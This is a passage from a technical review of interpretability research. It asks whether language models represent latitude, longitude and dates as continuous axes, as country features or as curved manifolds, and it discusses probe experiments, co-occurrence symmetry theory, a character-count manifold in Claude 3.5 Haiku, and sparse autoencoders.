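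Refitting the probe raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.55, which is evidence against the model encoding latitude only along a single axis. If an activation were one latitude axis plus noise of the same kind in every country, then with enough training data the direction that best separates countries would also best order the towns inside them, and refitting would not improve the correlation. The model must therefore hold some of the information about where countries are in directions that don't help order towns within them.

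*There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) supports the same conclusion. It trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict each place's position in three dimensions, with coordinates such as $\cos(\text{latitude})\cos(\text{longitude})$. The average error was 535 miles. If the activations had contained only a straight latitude axis and a straight longitude axis, a linear probe could not have formed those products. Country features can supply them, because the probe can assign each country three numbers instead of two, but a curved sheet can supply them too. The study also removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model failed to name their country, and the places that remain are those where a sum of country features works best.

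*LEACE* also gives a formula for an eraser that works without category labels for each item. This eraser has to delete every direction along which the category averages differ. If latitude were a single axis, the country averages would differ along it, so the eraser would delete the axis and all the order inside countries. Barenholtz subtracted the average for each place's true country, which could leave the axis intact. Repeating his test with that eraser would give a low within-country correlation even for a model with a perfect axis.

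### Finer categories could supply the remaining order

If the model had only unrelated country features, every Norwegian town would have the same activation after the subtraction, apart from noise unrelated to latitude, and the within-country correlation would be zero. The correlation is 0.55 over thousands of test places for Llama-2-7B, and 0.47 and 0.49 for Pythia, so neither can have only unrelated country features.

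However, a model needs very little information to produce such a correlation. If a country's places are spread evenly from south to north, one yes/no feature for "in the northern half" explains three quarters of the variance in latitude and gives a correlation of 0.87. The model would reach 0.55 if it had that feature right for only 40% of places and had no information about the rest.

Barenholtz's country oracle puts all the places in a country at a single point, yet its correlation within continents is 0.92 for latitude and 0.82 for longitude, compared with 0.80 and 0.50 for Llama-2. Since country labels alone give a higher correlation, Llama-2's 0.80 doesn't by itself show that the model has a continuous map. State and province labels could produce the order within countries in the same way, and some of the place names include the state or province. The within-country correlation also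 pools all countries and measures position in degrees, so large countries with many places, such as the United States, influence it most.

Models have some knowledge of position within a country. *GPSBench* (2026) gave language models coordinates and asked for the place. Across models, 59 to 97% of answers had the right country, 26 to 73% the right state or province, and 1 to 23% the right city. The paper describes this as coarse knowledge without a dense mapping to cities. But a model that stored position as a continuous, imprecise value would show the same pattern, because an error of 200 km usually leaves the country right and the city wrong.

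The subtraction can be repeated with smaller groups to find out. The US dataset has about 30,000 places, which is roughly 480 training places for each state. A researcher would subtract each state's average activation, refit the probe and measure the correlation within states:

- State features alone would leave a correlation of zero.
- A noisy axis would leave some, but less than before. If states account for 90% of the latitude variance within a country, an axis that gives 0.55 within countries would give about 0.20 within states.
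- County or city features would also leave some, which would disappear when the researcher subtracted county or city averages.

With about 6,000 test places, chance correlations are around 0.013 in size, so a correlation of 0.20 would be easy to distinguish from zero. Poor estimates of a state's average would have little effect, because they shift all of its places by the same amount, which doesn't change the within-state correlation.

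The existing data are too weak to answer this question for a single city. *How High Is 0.6?* compared the New York probes with predictions from the spelling of the names and concluded that the published scores cannot distinguish a city-level map from lexical cues. Subtracting neighbourhood averages would require a city whose places the model encodes better.

Even if a probe ordered places correctly within the smallest groups, it would remain unclear whether the model has a shared direction for north. Equalizing the countries' averages does not remove all information about country, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that nonlinear predictors may still recover the category. A French town's activation can still contain a feature for Brittany or Provence, which occurs in no other country. With thousands of weights, a linear probe can learn that Brittany is in the north of France and Lapland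 is in the north of Finland, even if no direction represents north in both countries.

Combining the subtraction with a country holdout would expose this. A researcher would train the within-country probe on every country except Norway and check whether it puts Tromsø north of Oslo. The probe would pass if it relied on a shared latitude direction, but not if it relied on regional features, unless those features reflected something common to many countries, such as a cold climate. Barenholtz's holdouts remove larger groups, and he did not combine them with the subtraction.

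### Whole continents and whole periods

For the continent test, Barenholtz sorted the places into Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, trained a probe on four of these groups and used it to predict the coordinates of places in the fifth. He fixed the layer in advance, at 60% of the model's depth, and pooled the predictions for all five groups. For Llama-2, $R^2$ was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when he split the same places at random.

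These scores are worse than predicting the overall average, but that average includes the missing continent, so no probe could have learned it from the remaining data. With five equally common continents, leaving one out moves the average of the rest away from it. If all the variance lay between continents, a probe that always predicted this new average would be 1.25 times as far off as the overall average, so its squared errors would be 1.56 times as large and its $R^2$ would be −0.56.

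When a continent is left out of training, the probe on Llama-2 predicts its longitudes about as well as a probe with no information on that continent would, and its latitudes probably a little better. The median error in longitude was 152.5° with the Americas left out and 147.8° with Oceania left out. The median error in latitude was 54.4° for Oceania but only 6.5° for Asia, which lies close to the average latitude of the other continents anyway.

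With two straight axes, the probe would have put Oceania in the right place, so the result is strong evidence against them. It doesn't distinguish among the alternatives, because a probe would misplace a continent left out of its training data if the model used unrelated category features, nested ones, or a curved sheet. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives a curved sheet for places, and a probe's readings of one become inaccurate far from the training data.

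The probes did better on dates. Barenholtz divided the figures by year of death into five periods of roughly equal size and held out each period in turn. The pooled $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for GloVe and Word2Vec.

| Period left out (year of death) | Median error, Llama-2-7B | Median error, GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to AD 1150 | 509 years | 644 years |
| 1151 to 1385 | 133 years | 174 years |
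| 1386 to 1599 | 108 years | 156 years |
| 1600 to 1814 | 97 years | 183 years |
| 1815 to 2021 | 337 years | 398 years |

The best evidence comes from the period 1600 to 1814. Figures outside this period died around 1300 on average, so guessing that average would give an error of about 400 years. The Llama-2 probe's error was 97 years, slightly less than its median error of 101 years under a random split. Its error of 108 years for 1386 to 1599 is weaker evidence, because the average death year for the other periods is already close to that range.

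The probe can fill a gap of two centuries when it has training data on both sides, but it fails at the ends of the timeline. It dates people who died after 1815 several centuries too early, whereas giving them all the last date in its training data would have missed by only about a century. A time axis strong enough to determine the probe's output by itself would not produce this pattern. Features shared between neighbouring periods would, because they would help within the range of the training data but not beyond it.

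### The same map from fixed word vectors

A commenter on jacob_drori's post suspected that very simple models would give a similar map, because the names of nearby places are statistically associated. Barenholtz's main comparison tests this idea. Predictions from the average of the GloVe vectors for the words in each name, with no processing of context, reach an $R^2$ of about 0.5 for both places and years of death.

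Averaged word vectors have an obvious handicap, because they can't tell which Paris or which Henry a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia entity its own fixed vector. These vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. On those items the results were:

| Source | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, figures |
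|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia's $R^2$ on coordinates and come within 0.02 of Llama-2's on years of death, but their typical error on places is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama-2's. Barenholtz calls them an existence proof rather than a fair competitor, since each vector already belongs to a known entity, while a language model has to identify the entity from its name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of much of the data.

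Barenholtz's comparison tests whether a readable map shows that a model has gone beyond associations between words, and his results show that it need not. The comparison doesn't address whether latitude is stored as a continuous axis or a sum of yes/no features, since a fixed vector could store it either way.

Removing the 20 dimensions of GloVe that best capture country names lowers the $R^2$ for latitude by 0.095, about three times the loss from doing the same with matched random words. Most of the signal survives, so country names don't account for all of it. Barenholtz also found words whose similarity to a place name rises or falls with the place's coordinates. Southern places are closer to "dengue" and "mozambican", and eastern ones to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", with correlations of up to 0.45. Disease and spelling cross borders, so words like these could help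 a probe estimate a country's position without naming the country.

Barenholtz tested how much of this the language models share by removing from their activations everything that a linear map could predict from the static vectors. Llama-2's $R^2$ on coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. But both the activations and the static vectors encode the country, so he repeated the test after subtracting country averages. Removing the remaining static structure lowered the within-country correlations from 0.55 and 0.53 to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same variance hardly changed them. Most of the order within countries therefore cannot be predicted linearly from the static vectors. The correlation within centuries, which was already weak, fell from 0.13 to 0.03.

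Barenholtz also applied static word vectors to the "pain direction" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found in 25 language models (*The Pain Axis*, 2026) and to emotion directions reported in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The word vectors recovered much of the published separation between categories. The models in *The Pain Axis* respond more strongly to harm aimed at the model than to a user's suffering. Tagliabue and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that word vectors do not reproduce this difference.

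Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack internal maps. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and he notes that larger ones may contain more than coarse sorting or handle missing continents better. Nobody has reported a within-country correlation for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. His method separates shared from unshared structure only linearly, and averaging word vectors ignores word order, so it probably understates what word associations can provide. He proposes testing items whose described location or date conflicts with what their names and neighbouring words suggest. His experiments read activations but never change them to see how the model's answer is affected, so they don't show whether Llama-2 uses the order within countries.

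## Why the text itself makes neighbouring categories similar

Barenholtz recovered a rough map from word vectors built only from counts of which words appear near each other, so ordinary text must contain some geographical information. *Language encodes geographical information* had already found this in newspapers in 2009, for the 50 largest US cities. Its algorithm placed cities close together if their names were used in similar ways, and the resulting positions correlated with the cities' true latitudes and longitudes.

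*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), explains such layouts mathematically. The theory is relevant to the dispute about latitude because it predicts when the vectors for a set of categories will be unrelated and when they will be arranged in order.

### From counts to vectors

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in English Wikipedia, keeping the 25,000 most common words, which left 2.72 billion words of text. They counted two words as a pair if they were at most 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of all pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ the overall share of word $i$. Common words often meet by chance, so the theory works with the excess over chance:

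$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} .$$

Two words that appear together as often as expected by chance score 0. Words that appear together three times as often score 1, and words that do so nine times as often score 1.6. The score can't exceed 2, and words that never appear together score −2.

Word2vec learns its vectors from these same pairs, and earlier work had shown that the result is close to an explicit formula. An eigenvector of $M^\star$ is a list $\phi$, with one number per word, that $M^\star$ only rescales: $M^\star\phi = \lambda\phi$. The factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. With the eigenvectors in decreasing order of $\lambda$, the vector for word $i$ is

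$$w_i = \big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1(i),\; \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,\phi_2(i),\; \dots,\; \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,\phi_d(i)\big).$$

If $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues and $d$ is large enough to include all the eigenvalues, then $\langle w_i, w_j\rangle = M^\star_{ij}$, so the co-occurrence table is the similarity matrix. This matrix determines what a probe predicts for places that weren't in its training data. A smaller $d$ keeps only the strongest patterns in the table.

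The theory's main assumption concerns words that name points on a scale, such as months or years. It says that their co-occurrence, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between the points:

$$M^\star_{ij} = C(|x_i - x_j|).$$

January and February should then have the same score as June and July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount doesn't change their score.

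### Fading similarity produces waves

For points evenly spaced around a circle, translation symmetry alone determines the eigenvectors. They are sine and cosine waves, whatever the function $C$ is. The function only sets how strong each wave is. Suppose that one circuit has length 2 and that similarity falls exponentially with distance, as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, added up over repeated circuits. With many points, the wave that completes $n$ cycles per circuit has amplitude proportional to

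$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}} .$$

If $\sigma$ is three months, waves with two cycles a year have 32% as much variance as waves with one cycle, and waves with three cycles have 15% as much. At high frequencies, the amplitude falls in proportion to $1/n$. The sine and cosine with one cycle trace a circle, and adding the next wave bends the circle into a saddle shape.

A historical timeline doesn't wrap around, so its waves don't complete whole numbers of cycles. The first wave rises along most of the timeline and the second is U-shaped, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) had derived the same shape for points on a line whose similarity decays exponentially with distance.

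Because the similarity is exponential, the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2(1-e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma})$, which is proportional to the gap when the gap is small. Finely spaced thresholds also give a squared distance proportional to the gap, whereas on a smooth curve it is proportional to the gap squared. The curve in this theory is therefore closer to a long list of "later than" features than it looks in the rounded plots.

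### Adding waves up to a coordinate

None of these waves is a straight line, but a weighted sum of them can come close to one. Between −1 and 1,

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac12 \sin 2\pi x + \tfrac13 \sin 3\pi x - \dots\right).$$

A linear probe can learn these weights. One sine wave leaves 39% of the variance in $x$ unexplained, two leave 24%, five leave 11% and ten leave 6%. The unexplained fraction is roughly $0.61/R$ after $R$ waves.

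A map needs many more components than a timeline, because waves can run across it in every direction and only those running exactly north-south help with latitude. Karkada and colleagues proved that, for a regular grid in $D$ dimensions, a probe on the top $r$ components can reduce the squared error at least as fast as $r^{-1/D}$. With 100 components, by their formula, the error is at most 1.2% of the variance on a timeline and at most 12% on a map. Guaranteeing 1.2% on a map would take about 7,900 components.

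This would explain why, as Gurnee and Tegmark gave their probes more principal components, the predicted order of places improved much sooner than the predicted coordinates. A few slow waves are enough for a rough order, but exact degrees need many faster ones. The amplitudes of these faster waves shrink about as quickly as the contributions they have to make to the prediction, so each wave needs about the same weight as the last but removes less error. A ridge penalty or noise will therefore limit how many of them the probe can use.

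### Three shapes of similarity

The theory's formulas also cover the codes at issue for latitude. The cases below are an inference from the theory, since Karkada and colleagues did not apply it to country features. Take four towns spaced evenly along a road running north, with a national border between the second and the third. Three possible similarity matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
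\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.25&0.13\\0.5&1&0.5&0.25\\0.25&0.5&1&0.5\\0.13&0.25&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

**Identity.** If each name co-occurs more than chance only with itself, $M^\star$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and every name has its own perpendicular direction. This can't fully describe towns, because a probe trained on some towns would then be unable to predict anything about a new one. If the four names are countries, each country has its own indicator, unrelated to the others.

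If co-occurrence is high within each country and the same between any two countries, the eigenvectors are constant within each country. All the towns in a country then share one vector, and the vectors amount to country features. For categories nested inside larger ones, Nava and Wyart fitted $1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$ to the co-occurrence $M^\star$ of words $d$ steps apart on their category tree, so each extra step cuts $M^\star$ to about 29% of its previous value.

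If co-occurrence falls steadily with distance and doesn't depend on the border, the towns lie along a curve, or on a sheet in two dimensions.

The second and third towns are as far apart as the first and second, but there is a border between them. Their similarity is 0 in the block matrix and 0.5 in the smooth one. Researchers can therefore resolve part of the dispute over latitude by measuring how much less similar the activations are for two places separated by a border than for two places equally far apart in the same country. They would also have to check whether similarity falls with distance inside a country, which it does not do in a pure block.

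Both could be true at once. Diaconis and colleagues found such a mixture in the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. They defined similarity so that it fell exponentially with the share of votes on which two members disagreed. The first component separated the parties and was about 17 times as strong as the second. The second mainly ordered one party's members from left to right, and the third mainly ordered the other's.

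They explained the pattern with two groups, where similarity fades within each group and is absent between them. If countries were like those parties, a model could represent the north-south order of French towns and that of Norwegian towns in unrelated directions. A probe trained on the French towns then couldn't order the Norwegian ones.

The House data also show that threshold features can together produce a curve. Each entry records a yes, a no or a missed vote, and in the model that Diaconis and colleagues used, each bill has a cut-point on the left-right scale that divides its supporters from its opponents. A smooth decline in similarity would therefore rule out unrelated country features, but it would not show whether the language model builds its order from yes/no parts.

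### Months, years and states

Months fit the theory well. In Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur depends mainly on the interval between them, and an exponential curve closely fits the decline as the interval grows, except for a month's score with itself. That exception changes the variance of every wave by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how the waves rank by variance. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the test on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. A rule that used only the interval between two months accounted for 87% of the variance in their co-occurrence scores.

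Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle of months in word vectors and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted open curve in both. Distance in time did not fully explain the shape of either year curve. The word-vector curve has kinks around the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers heavily. Gemma receives each year as separate digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations despite being a century apart. A feature for "ends in 35" would also make them similar.

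For geography, they used the 48 contiguous US states. Their theoretical matrix was $10\,e^{-d/20}$, where $d$ is the distance in degrees between the centres of two states, and they chose both constants by eye. The matrix predicts that the strongest components vary slowly across the map. Similar patterns appeared in word vectors, in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a model that converts a whole text into one vector. For Gemma 2 2B, they left out the first component because it mostly picked out states whose names have two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia.

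This is good evidence that the vectors for neighbouring states are related, but weaker evidence that their similarity declines smoothly with distance. A hierarchy of regions, such as the South and New England, would also put broad geographical contrasts first. The comparison was made by eye and did not include such a hierarchy. Because the test uses one vector per state, it also can't detect any order among the towns within a state.

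### A circle without its own counts

Months might form a circle only because texts list them together. To test this, Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to its chance value, which makes all 144 month-to-month entries of $M^\star$ zero. They then computed new 1,000-dimensional word vectors. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their similarity matrix was close to the deleted co-occurrence table.

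The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" have the opposite pattern. Vectors for the months and just ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but it could not be recovered when the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were used instead. As more seasonal words were added, the error fell in proportion to one over the square root of their number.

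In the idealised theory, vectors long enough to include every eigenvector would reproduce the deleted entries as zeros. The actual vectors are shorter and keep only the strongest patterns, including a seasonal pattern that runs through many words. Its eigenvalue grows with the number of words involved, so changing 144 of the 625 million entries hardly affects it.

The same mechanism could make Norway and Sweden similar in a text that never mentioned them together, if both appeared near the same words about snow, fjords or Vikings. Diseases and spelling conventions, which Barenholtz found to vary with latitude and longitude, could also contribute. So counting how often place names appear together isn't enough to predict how similar their vectors will be.

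### Distance and borders in real text

How well the distance assumption holds for places depends on the text. *Onomastics 2.0* (2013) compared the co-occurrence patterns of city names with the distances between the cities. Similarity and average distance were strongly correlated in Wikipedia but not significantly correlated on Twitter. *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles* (2018) cites an earlier finding that the relatedness of places in news articles falls with distance more slowly than people's movements between them do.

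Borders matter too, at least for the strongest links. In *Do more interactions mean stronger relationships?*, Wang took each pair of the 100 largest European cities and counted the English Wikipedia pages that named both in a single paragraph. Paris and London appeared together most often, but not much more than their fame would predict. The ten pairs that appeared together most often relative to chance were each within a single country, including Duisburg and Dortmund, Palermo and Catania, and Wroclaw and Gdansk.

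Distance alone doesn't determine how often texts mention two cities together. Wroclaw is about 375 km from Gdansk and about 295 km from Berlin, but Wroclaw and Gdansk appear together 141 times as often as chance predicts, while Wroclaw and Berlin are not among the top ten pairs, which all score at least 100. This measure favours cities that texts rarely mention, so part of the difference may come from Berlin being mentioned often.

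The effect on the vectors could still be small, because the formula for $M^\star$ compresses high ratios. A ratio of 141 gives an $M^\star$ of 1.97, and a ratio of 20 gives 1.81. A large drop in the raw counts at the border might therefore be only a modest drop in the similarity matrix. Measuring $M^\star$ for many pairs of towns, matched for distance, would show how strongly the text itself produces country blocks.

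### Gaps and edges

A coordinate made of waves should be reliable in a gap between training places and unreliable beyond them. The probe's weights make the waves add up to a straight line over the training range, but nothing keeps the sum straight further out, where each wave changes direction at a different point.

Exponential similarity gives a simple formula for what happens there. The distance from a new place beyond the edge to any training place is the distance $d$ to the outermost training place plus the rest of the way, and exponentials of sums multiply. Every similarity is therefore the outermost place's similarity multiplied by $e^{-d/\sigma}$, and without noise the probe outputs

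$$\hat y = b + (y_{\text{last}} - b)\,e^{-d/\sigma},$$

where $b$ is the regression's constant term and $y_{\text{last}}$ is the value at the outermost training place.

In the earlier example, the probe is trained at 15°, 25°, 55° and 65°, with $\sigma = 20°$ and a constant of 40°. In the gap between 25° and 55°, it is nearly right, giving 35.4° for a place at 35° and 44.6° for one at 45°. For a place at 75° it gives 55.2°, and for one at 85° it gives 49.2°, so its estimate falls as the true latitude rises. With a threshold code, the probe would give 65° for both of these places, and with a continuous axis it would give their correct latitudes.

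Barenholtz's results for dates fit this pattern. His probe did fairly well on a missing period in the middle of the timeline, but it put people who died after 1815 well before the last date in its training data. Noise and the ridge penalty could also have pulled those dates back, so the results support fading similarity but don't prove it. If the same argument holds for countries, a missing Austria, with familiar places on every side, should be much easier to locate than a missing Oceania.

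Karkada and colleagues did not test this prediction. In their decoding experiment, they trained probes on 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on the other years, nearly all of which fell between training years.

### Limits and other symmetries

The proofs apply to word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector. For language models, the evidence is that their activations resemble the theory's predictions. Context changes those activations in ways the theory doesn't describe. When the prompt is only the word "May", which is also a verb, Gemma's activation lies away from the circle of months. When "May" follows the words "The month of the year is", this distortion fades from layer to layer.

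The exact formulas also need evenly spaced points, but towns cluster, so Karkada and colleagues had to calculate the eigenvectors for the US states numerically. The requirement that no eigenvalue be negative fails in real text, where about half are negative. A modified version of the theory allows for this, but Karkada and colleagues used the simple version for their predictions. That version gets the relative sizes of the waves right but usually gets their overall size wrong. The theory is also untested on obscure places. Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset has more names than these experiments have words in their vocabulary.

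Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other symmetries. They proved that when co-occurrence stays the same under a group of transformations, such as rotations of a sphere, that group determines the waves. In Bach's chorales, moving chords up or down in pitch and turning them upside down leaves their co-occurrence roughly unchanged. From this, the theory correctly predicts that the chords' vectors form the circle of fifths. On a sphere, the slowest waves are the three coordinates of a point in space, which are the same three numbers that jacob_drori's probes read for places on Earth.

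Their spherical example is the night sky. For 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, the angle between two objects accounted for 49% of the variance in the similarity of their activations. In the 17-million-word Wikipedia sample, the co-occurrence of these objects was almost unrelated to their positions. The relation did appear in four star-watching guides totalling only 131,000 words, but Storan and colleagues had picked those four out of 24 astronomy books because they showed it.

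## Discrete features that tile a continuous curve

The co-occurrence theory predicts that months and years lie on curves, but it doesn't show how a language model would use a curve. The most detailed evidence on that concerns the number of characters since the last line break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, keeps this count. Gurnee had earlier drawn the 2023 map with Tegmark.

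A lot of text has lines of fixed width, including source code, old emails and court rulings. To predict the line breaks in such text, a model has to compute how full the current line is, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit. It has to infer all this from tokens, which vary in length and carry no character counts. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

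### A good linear probe without an axis

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, higher than any linear-probe score for Llama-2's map. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this would mean a typical error of about five characters. Gurnee and colleagues deny that this score shows that the model represents the count along a single line. They started with such probes but made little progress until they looked at features from a dictionary.

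The dictionary had 10 million features and came from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. Ten of the features respond to the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Each feature's activation rises smoothly to a peak and then falls. Two features are active for most counts, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, show a similar pattern.

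A probe can recover the count by weighting each feature by the count at which it peaks. Blending features at 40° and 50° could store the latitude of Marseille in the same way, so a high $R^2$ doesn't require a continuous axis.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The first six principal components hold 95% of the variance among these averages. If the model stored the count on one straight axis, a single component would hold all of it, and if each count had an unrelated direction of the same length, six would hold about 4%. The averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components.

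Similarity along this curve oscillates. Nearby counts have similar vectors, counts further apart have a negative cosine, and still more distant ones have a positive cosine again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", and reproduce it with points on a circle. They start with 150 dimensions, where each point can resemble its near neighbours and be perpendicular to all the rest, and then keep only the best five. This discards the faster waves that the co-occurrence theory describes. If the remaining waves have equal strength, the cosine between two points an angle $\theta$ apart is

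$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}.$$

The similarity between two points on the circle falls from 1 to 0 when they are 72° apart, reaches −0.25 near 104°, returns to 0 at 144° and ends at 0.2 at 180°. The most distant points are therefore more alike than points at a medium distance. If a model packed places into few dimensions, its representation of Norway could be more similar to that of Kenya than to that of Egypt. A researcher who expected similarity to fall steadily with distance would then wrongly conclude that the representations don't lie on a curve.

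### Why one direction is too few and 150 are too many

Suppose two adjacent counts have to be a distance $\delta$ apart for the model to distinguish them despite noise. On a straight axis, the vectors for 1 and 150 would then be $149\delta$ apart, so some counts would need very long vectors. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before each processing step, which preserves only their direction. A straight line covers less than 180° as seen from the origin, so 150 counts along it would be at most about 1.2° apart on average. A curve that winds through six dimensions can keep adjacent counts further apart without using long vectors.

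With 150 perpendicular directions, the counts would be easy to tell apart. But the model would use 150 dimensions for one quantity, and it also has to represent the line width, the characters remaining and the length of each token. Estimation errors would also be a problem. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to choose among the 150 counts, the typical error was five characters. With perpendicular directions, mistaking 42 for 45 would change the activation as much as mistaking it for 140, whereas on a curve a small error in the count changes the activation only slightly.

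The model also uses the curve to detect when a line is nearly full. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens into the current one, choosing those tokens by a score based on an inner product. The line-break token at the end of the previous line holds that line's width, on a curve of its own. Some heads apply a matrix that shifts the two curves relative to each other, so that a count of $i$ lines up with a width slightly larger than $i$. The score is then high only when the line is nearly full. If the count and the width each lay on a single axis, the score would be proportional to their product, so it would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

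The output of one such head is too similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters to tell them apart. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the sum separates all the values.

This is a good reason for a model to keep character counts on a curve, but it doesn't directly apply to latitude. A model has to compare a count with a width on every line of wrapped text, while it seldom has to compare two latitudes precisely in ordinary prose.

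### Changing the count

Two experiments tested whether the model uses this curve. In the first, at one early layer, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the part of the activation along the top principal components of the 150 averages. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same size.

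The other experiment replaced one count with another. It used a passage with 50-character lines that stops after "also called", 42 characters into the line. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. Gurnee and colleagues changed the activation $h$ to

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c ,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$. They made the change at the last two tokens, in three adjacent early layers, and tried a range of values for $c$. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

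The model's line breaks therefore depend on these six dimensions. The experiment can't show whether the dimensions contain discrete features or a curve, because replacing $\mu_{42}$ with $\mu_{20}$ turns some of the ten features down and others up, and also moves the activation along the curve.

### Ten features and one curve

Both descriptions can be true because they refer to the same vectors. Let $d_i$ be the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(c)$ its average strength at count $c$. Then the curve is approximately

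$$\gamma(c) \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{10} f_i(c)\, d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. For any single count, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of features. As $c$ runs from 1 to 150, the sum traces out a curve. The curve that Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt from the ten features stays close to the 150 averages, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

They call this a duality, and prefer the curve here because it is simpler. To describe how count and width are compared using features, they need a separate interaction for every pair of features, whereas a single shift along the curve describes all of these interactions. They call the extra detail a "complexity tax". But they found the curve only after the features had helped them locate it, and they could draw it only because they already knew that it represented a number they could measure.

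The duality depends on the features having graded strengths. Ten on/off features with overlapping ranges would have 20 endpoints, which could divide the scale into at most 21 stretches of about seven characters each. Rounding each count to the middle of its stretch would typically cause an error of two characters, less than the probes' error of five. So the probes' accuracy can't show that the strengths are graded.

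Averages can't show whether the model fills in the curve between the features. If the model misjudges the count by about five characters, a feature that is fully on from 35 to 55 and off elsewhere would appear to rise and fall smoothly when averaged over many tokens. In their study of bracket depth and other ordered quantities, Bassi and Tomar similarly caution that averages can lie near a line even when the activations of individual tokens do not. Plotting individual tokens would be a better test.

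The pattern found in Claude also appears in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the work with lines of 150 characters. The best linear probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, three principal components held at least 94% of the variance among the average activations. Public dictionaries for Gemma and Llama also contained hill-shaped features, and the peaks of the 20 most variable ones covered almost the whole line. GPT-2 predicted line breaks poorly, and it had a probe $R^2$ of only 0.36 and a less orderly curve.

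The labels that another language model wrote for these features often omitted their link to position. A label such as "Norway" or "France" for a dictionary feature could be similarly incomplete if the feature's strength also varied with location.

### What a sparse autoencoder does with a curve

If a researcher found a feature for France in a dictionary, would that show that the model stores countries as separate features? A sparse autoencoder converts each activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

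$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW), \qquad \hat{x} = zD .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $D$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts $W$ and $D$ to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping few features active. Some versions penalise the total strength of the features, and others allow only the $k$ strongest to be active. The researcher chooses the number of features and how strict the limit is. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the learned directions as estimates of a model's features, and these estimates still need checking.

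Bhalla and colleagues asked what such a dictionary does when the model's activations contain curves and surfaces. They say that the autoencoder captures a manifold if one small group of features, $S^*$, can rebuild every point $x_m$ on it:

$$\Big\| x_m - \sum_{i\in S^*} z_i(x_m)\, D_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon .$$

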